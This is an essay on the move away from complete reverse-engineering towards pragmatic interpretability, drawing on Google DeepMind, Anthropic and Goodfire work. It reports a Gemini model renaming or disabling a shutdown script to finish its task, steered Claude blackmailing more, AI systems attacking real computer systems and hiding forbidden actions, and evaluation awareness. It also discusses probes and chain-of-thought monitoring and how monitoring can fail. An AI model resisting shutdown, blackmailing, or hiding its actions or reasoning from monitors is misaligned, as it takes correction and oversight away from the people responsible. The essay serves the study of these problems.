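A model organism would allow a cleaner check. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several that act differently under evaluation. Researchers know how such a model should behave when it doesn't suspect it is being evaluated, so they can see whether steering brings out that behaviour or some other kind of misconduct.

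In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods, and the December post also describes a vector from a single pair of prompts as the best method. But Anthropic's experiment was not really a controlled comparison of SAE vectors and prompt-pair vectors, because Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand and did not match them across the two kinds. In longer simulated conversations, steering with the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and steering with the fictional-versus-real pair both increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One pair of sentences therefore did at least roughly as well as SAEs that took far more effort to build, which is enough to justify trying the sentences first. However, the evidence that these representations grew during training came from the SAEs.

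### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's own showcase began with a finding by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar environment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a command to fetch maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next use of the command will shut the machine down, so if the model allows the shutdown, it can't submit its answers.

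The team ran each version of the instructions 1,000 times and counted how often the model used the command straight away:

| Instructions or set-up | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned that a shutdown notice may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
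| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Apart from the 7%, every action counted as a failure, even an attempt to save the answers first, so the other 93% was not all sabotage. After the warning, the failures did include attempts to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

To find out why, the researchers read the model's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and the researchers tested that idea with the clearer prompt. The new prompt also told the model to keep using the command, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a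 shutdown. That addition may explain some of the gain from 84% to 100%. Given the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied fully over 500 runs.

A perfect score over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified prompts had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they did less well than the team's wording in the team's environment. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted even with the team's instructions. The team could not examine those closed models, but guessed that they may be inclined to treat a shutdown script as another coding puzzle.

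One commenter on LessWrong thought the study had missed what was worrying. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable model may work out for itself that it should stay on, and an explicit order may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. A reply defending the study distinguished a model that resists shutdown to finish its current task from one that has come to preserve itself in general, and argued that the first was enough to explain all the data. That seems right, but the commenter was worried about the first kind too. The experiment is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but weaker evidence for the team's later summary that Gemini was "simply confused", since a model that understood the conflict and ranked the task higher could have produced the same results.

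It works better as an example of method minimalism. Reading and then prompting narrowed down the explanation without white-box tools, which took a lot of compute to run on a model of that size.

### The companion agenda and the work so far

In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind uses the procedure to choose research areas. The team thinks interpretability is good at providing qualitative insight but poor at providing complete or precise explanations, so they look for problems where partial explanations are useful.

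The team calls one of its research areas the science of misalignment. If a model introduces a security flaw into important code, developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for different responses. Gathering evidence about one incident is much easier than proving that a model is safe in general. Other work would support neighbouring areas of safety, for example by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, showing what a safety technique changed in a model, or keeping chains of thought informative enough to monitor. The team also wants to use a model's internals to influence training, though it warns that any such method has to compete with getting better data.

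The team pays special attention to reasoning models because most existing tools are designed to analyse the computation for a single token. The team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can do around 100 sequential steps for one token, and so around 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. Each token is also sampled at random, which breaks gradient-based methods. One workaround is to regenerate the rest of the reasoning many times, say 100, from just before a sentence and again from just after it. If the chance of a correct answer differs between the two, the sentence affected the result. The list also includes agents that do interpretability research, methods for comparing two models, and searches through large collections of transcripts for odd behaviour.

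The team had already tried the last of these on transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, using language models as graders. The team found some evaluation awareness and what looked like frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google DeepMind says this work was much less productive until the researchers had a North Star in mind.

Probes have gone furthest towards practical use. A linear probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, where a second language model used as a monitor would need billions. Google DeepMind proposes using probes as a first layer of monitoring, followed by checks that need more computation. It notes that many probes work poorly on long texts, while probes built on attention heads work well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), the clearest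 product of this work, grew out of a collaboration with Gemini Introspection, a Google workstream that added probes to production deployments of Gemini. The type of method that beat SAEs on harmful requests is therefore now part of a commercial product. This meets one of the team's standards for applied work, that people outside interpretability should want to use it. How much real misuse the probes catch is hard to measure, because nobody has a full count of the misuse.

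### Where proxy tasks can mislead

The team acknowledges that the main danger is that people who optimise hard for a proxy end up fitting its quirks. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Google DeepMind's remedy is for researchers to keep looking for flaws in their proxy and to replace it when it stops tracking the North Star, which depends on somebody noticing that it has.

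A related problem with comparing methods against baselines is that the winning method need not explain anything. One of the team's favourite proxy tasks is an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which researchers tried to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. The team favours it because it seems to test understanding itself. But the researchers had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, and the team concedes that some solutions amounted to a fancy text search. Such a search would succeed in this exercise but might be useless on a model whose training data holds no such documents.

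The team partly addresses this by asking for different evidence from different projects. A new method has to beat baselines, while an explanation has to make non-trivial predictions that come true. But benchmark scores can miss relevant evidence, such as how a result was found. In a project on hallucinations, researchers found latents that seemed to track whether a model had learned facts about a person or thing, and steering with them changed whether the model answered or replied "I don't know". The team admits that there are many ways to find a vector that disrupts such replies, but it found this result persuasive because the search for the latents had made no reference to refusing to answer.

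People also disagree about which models make good proxies. A commenter on the December post argued that future systems will be harder to evaluate, more aware of their situation and possibly scheming, so a model organism built to have those properties may be a better guide than an ordinary current model. For example, prefill attacks work now partly because models don't check for them, but researchers could train a model to do so and see which methods still work. One of the post's authors agreed that this was a good way to test a narrow, specified worry, but doubted that people could explore an artificial model freely and expect to learn something general. The two positions are compatible, and the Sonnet case shows why both kinds of model are needed. Researchers could find out that the problem had arrived only by studying a real model, but they needed a model with known behaviour to check whether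 the steering could be trusted.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet steering, finds objective tasks useful for validating results at the end of a project but not very helpful during it. His project started from curiosity about how the model would behave if steered towards thinking it was in deployment, and it blackmailed more. Lindsey thinks optimising for that result would have been harmful. Because of the confounder, a search for the vector that produces the most misconduct would favour vectors that cause misconduct directly. Optimising only for less talk of being tested wouldn't have been enough either, since several vectors suppressed such talk without changing the blackmail rate.

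This is awkward for the Google DeepMind team, because the leading example of its procedure did not come from following it. The team replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good research taste and early access to new frontier models, where almost any exploration is likely to find something, and that most of Google DeepMind's readers have neither advantage. Another commenter objected to the procedure's starting point, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have written a theory of change for their discoveries in advance. The Google DeepMind team accepts that its time limits may cause it to miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected work to do. It argues that most interpretability researchers already prefer undirected work, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good with a proxy task.

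## The dispute over giving up complete understanding

The team's old goal was to reverse-engineer networks completely or nearly so, hoping that a general understanding would eventually help with safety. Proxy tasks and time limits are compatible with that goal, as they are with almost any other, so dropping it was a separate decision. A reader can accept the new procedure and still think that decision was a mistake.

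### Why the team thinks the goal is out of reach

The obstacle closest to the team's own work is reconstruction error. SAEs and related tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that this part is going away. At least some of it is real content, because when researchers train larger SAEs, the new latents pick up concepts that were in the error of the smaller ones. The rest may include noise, such as the interference that superposition predicts between overlapping features, but nobody knows how much more content it contains.

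Superposition may also extend across layers. If a network spreads a concept over several layers, a researcher who studies one layer at a time never sees the whole of it.

Experiments on a model's parts have their own problem, called self-repair. Researchers often study a component by removing it and seeing what changes, but later components can make up for the loss. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and removing it causes a later component to add 2 points more than usual. The score falls by only 1 point, so the component looks a third as important as it was.

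Even a perfect account of how a model picks one token would leave a lot unexplained. Current models write long chains of thought, sampling each token at random. They also call outside tools, react to the results and hold conversations over many turns. All of this is part of the algorithm that a complete explanation would have to cover.

Self-repair distorts one type of experiment, and researchers can partly allow for it, for instance by holding the later components fixed. Better dictionaries might reduce the reconstruction error, but neither remedy would shorten a long agentic computation. Another option is to build models that are easy to interpret from the start, but the team doubts that the known techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

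The team thinks networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main qualitative factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded by studying the legible part and has made little progress on the rest. Google DeepMind says its decision does not depend on this view, but if it is right, each further step towards complete understanding will take more work and explain less.

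Complete understanding would still let researchers rule things out, which partial understanding can't do. A researcher who can read most of an activation might find signs of deception, but finding none would not prove the model honest, because the signs could be in the unread part. Nanda had already given up on this kind of assurance in an earlier post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that interpretability's problems did not look easier to solve than those of black-box testing, and that the field would probably not reach high reliability without a major paradigm shift. He still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, and thought it worth the investment even if it helped only with powerful systems short of superintelligence.

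### How far the claim goes

Some sceptics hold that meaningful interpretability is impossible. In his essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts responds to one version of this view, the argument that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless to people.

The Google DeepMind team makes a much weaker claim, which is only about what the next person to join the field should do. It can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering will succeed with more time and investment, and it wants that work to continue as one bet among several. Its claim about undirected research in general is limited in the same way.

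This makes the claim hard to refute. A breakthrough in reverse-engineering would not contradict it, since the team wanted some people to keep trying. Evidence that too few people were trying would count against it, but the team finds it hard to say how many people really do reverse-engineering, which is narrower than the curiosity-driven work it considers over-represented.

The team's more controversial view, by its own account, is that ambitious work should be judged like all other work, by success on tasks rather than by lower reconstruction error. It would welcome a very complicated method that verifiably worked. But someone trying to understand a whole network may need years of partial results before any beats a baseline. One LessWrong commenter proposed an exception for researchers who can explain both why a proxy task is hard to find and why their project is worth continuing without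 one. Someone replied that this was reasonable but a high bar.

The team answers "Maybe?" to the objection that it is just giving up, and concedes that in a strictly technical sense it is. It argues that its real goal was always for AGI to go well, and it doesn't think that requires near-complete reverse-engineering.

### Science and engineering

The longest argument under the December post was about whether much of AI safety had given up in this way. Richard, the commenter who had brought up Newton and Darwin, distinguished scientific work from engineering work on making models better aligned. He defined scientific work as work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. He counted ambitious interpretability as scientific work.

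He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering but might in practice drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies. Suppressing evaluation awareness, for example, could be a step in fixing a model, or it could end up being used mainly to show outsiders that models misbehave.

Rohin, another commenter, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from piecemeal work. He listed several kinds that could prevent a catastrophe, including chain-of-thought monitoring and the interpretability of reasoning models, though perhaps no one could tell beforehand that they would. He added that what Richard calls "engineering" includes much of what most people, and most academics, would call science.

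Both moderated their positions. Richard attributed his remark about everyone having given up to writing quickly and in some frustration, and said he did not believe that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. They still disagreed about how to treat work that might backfire. Richard considers mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are, to be nearly the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good. He is unsure whether most of the rest helps or harms. Rohin thinks any part of the field, science included, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects the engineering work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

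The discovery of the latents for known and unknown entities, described in the previous section, supports both sides. Researchers found them while exploring hallucinations without a fixed task, which supports the case for curiosity. But they did so with a very incomplete understanding of the model, which supports the team's case for giving up complete understanding as a goal.

Another commenter worried that curiosity had helped cause the problem, since it drove much of the progress in AI. Richard replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside when deep learning offered measurable results. On this account, the pursuit of metrics is more to blame than curiosity, though Richard admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

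David Bau, an interpretability researcher who had given the team feedback on its draft, also defended curiosity. At a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers asked for his opinion of the post. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts that he responded with the story of the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, whose craft was transformed in the 17th century in a way that reminded him of interpretability today.

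Historical examples like this one, or those of Newton and Darwin, are good evidence that important work need not begin with a theory of change. They are weaker evidence of how often open-ended work succeeds, because people remember the successes. The team's advice depends on how often such work succeeds and on how many researchers are already following their curiosity.

### Too late, or not far enough

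Other critics thought the team should have changed course earlier. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rested on a flawed assumption. They wrote in May, seven months before the team announced its new approach, and contrasted Google DeepMind's retreat in March with the optimism of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They described the retreat as a move away from mechanistic interpretability, but the team had cut back only its fundamental research on SAEs.

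A commenter on the December post, apparently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", blaming the field's excessive admiration for individual researchers. Enough readers disagreed that the commenter added a note expressing surprise.

So far the sceptics have been right about complete reverse-engineering, but the claim that interpretability research has provided no insight is harder to defend. The team credits the field with discovering that models plan ahead without stating the plan in their output, and with helping to explain cases of deception and blackmail in real models. A critic could reply that some of the team's favourite explanations, including the one for Gemini's resistance to shutdown, did not come from looking inside the model.

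*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the new approach from the opposite side. It argues that a field can't judge its work by both understanding and successful intervention, because the measurable standard crowds out the other. Its example is tools that describe a model's activations in words. Users can't trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the component that writes the explanations can describe thoughts the model never had. The post argues that such tools fail by both standards, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

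The team's rules allow more work on understanding than this suggests, since an explanation doesn't have to beat other methods on a benchmark. The post is more convincing as a warning about incentives, since a better score is easier to show to colleagues than a better explanation.

### Were neurons readable all along?

Most of this debate assumed that networks are hard to read in their original form. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged that assumption. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was a misdiagnosis. If he is right, SAEs were built to separate features that mostly weren't mixed together.

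Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

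He also attributes InceptionV1's unreadable late layers to its architecture. When researchers first studied the model, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After he applied ordinary architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, whereas superposition would predict neurons for arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

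Cammarata gives rough figures for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts the positive and negative extremes of each neuron separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

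Some of this difference comes from changing what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks neurons develop by starting to detect related things. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the final neuron might call it polysemantic, while Cammarata sees a single job with offshoots. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one job is taken to end and another to begin, and how many weak activations are included.

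*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, then tested how much the descriptions could predict.

| What the researchers did | Result |
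| --- | --- |
| Switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through the model | Language-model loss rose by 2.9% |
| Used a description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored |
| Wrote new text to activate a neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

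They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The results are strongest for strong activations. A rough idea of a neuron's topic might be enough to tell the passages that activate it most from random ones, so the 95% comes from a fairly easy test. The 73% comes from a harder test, but it covers only the range where the neuron is highly active. Tigges and colleagues report throughout that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better a description fits. This is close to Google DeepMind's picture of legible structure with a messy tail, except that Tigges and colleagues find the legible structure in the neurons themselves.

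If the findings hold up, they weaken the first two of the team's reasons for pessimism. A neuron is part of the model, so studying it directly involves no reconstruction error, although discarding weak activations reintroduces some. There would also be less reason to expect concepts to be hidden across layers. Self-repair and long agentic computations would be as difficult as before.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but asked what texts it relied on. The original hope for mechanistic interpretability was that it would explain unexpected behaviour and even anticipate the problems of models nobody had built yet. Predicting neurons on ordinary text says little about that. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, strings known to make models malfunction, and new patterns that a model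 has to learn from its prompt. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they would learn by reading the prompt.

Work published by Anthropic has tested neurons in roughly the way SAEs were tested in 2025. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers, which are still usually the better detectors for a known concept with labelled data. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also have the advantage of already being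 part of the model, while an SAE requires a second network.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's historical focus as a long-term agenda to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This horizon is shorter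 than that of Google DeepMind, which particularly emphasises the next two to five years.

Lindsey's first reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how training will affect later models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into these investigations and into explaining the causes publicly.

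Another reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, people who read their outputs will miss more of their mistakes and misconduct. Lindsey therefore considers white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, more urgent.

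This complicates Google DeepMind's advice to start with the chain of thought, which worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers are already supposed to move on when simple methods fail, but they may have to do so sooner. They may also miss the failure, because a chain of thought can look adequate even when it leaves out the important part. The same trend makes a model's internals more important, but it doesn't require anyone to understand them completely. A linear probe is also a white-box monitor, and it can flag a thought the model never wrote down if someone has found suitable examples to train it on.

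Anthropic's team is still doing some basic science on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Some of the new research describes cognition at different levels of abstraction, so a useful account no longer has to start with the smallest components.
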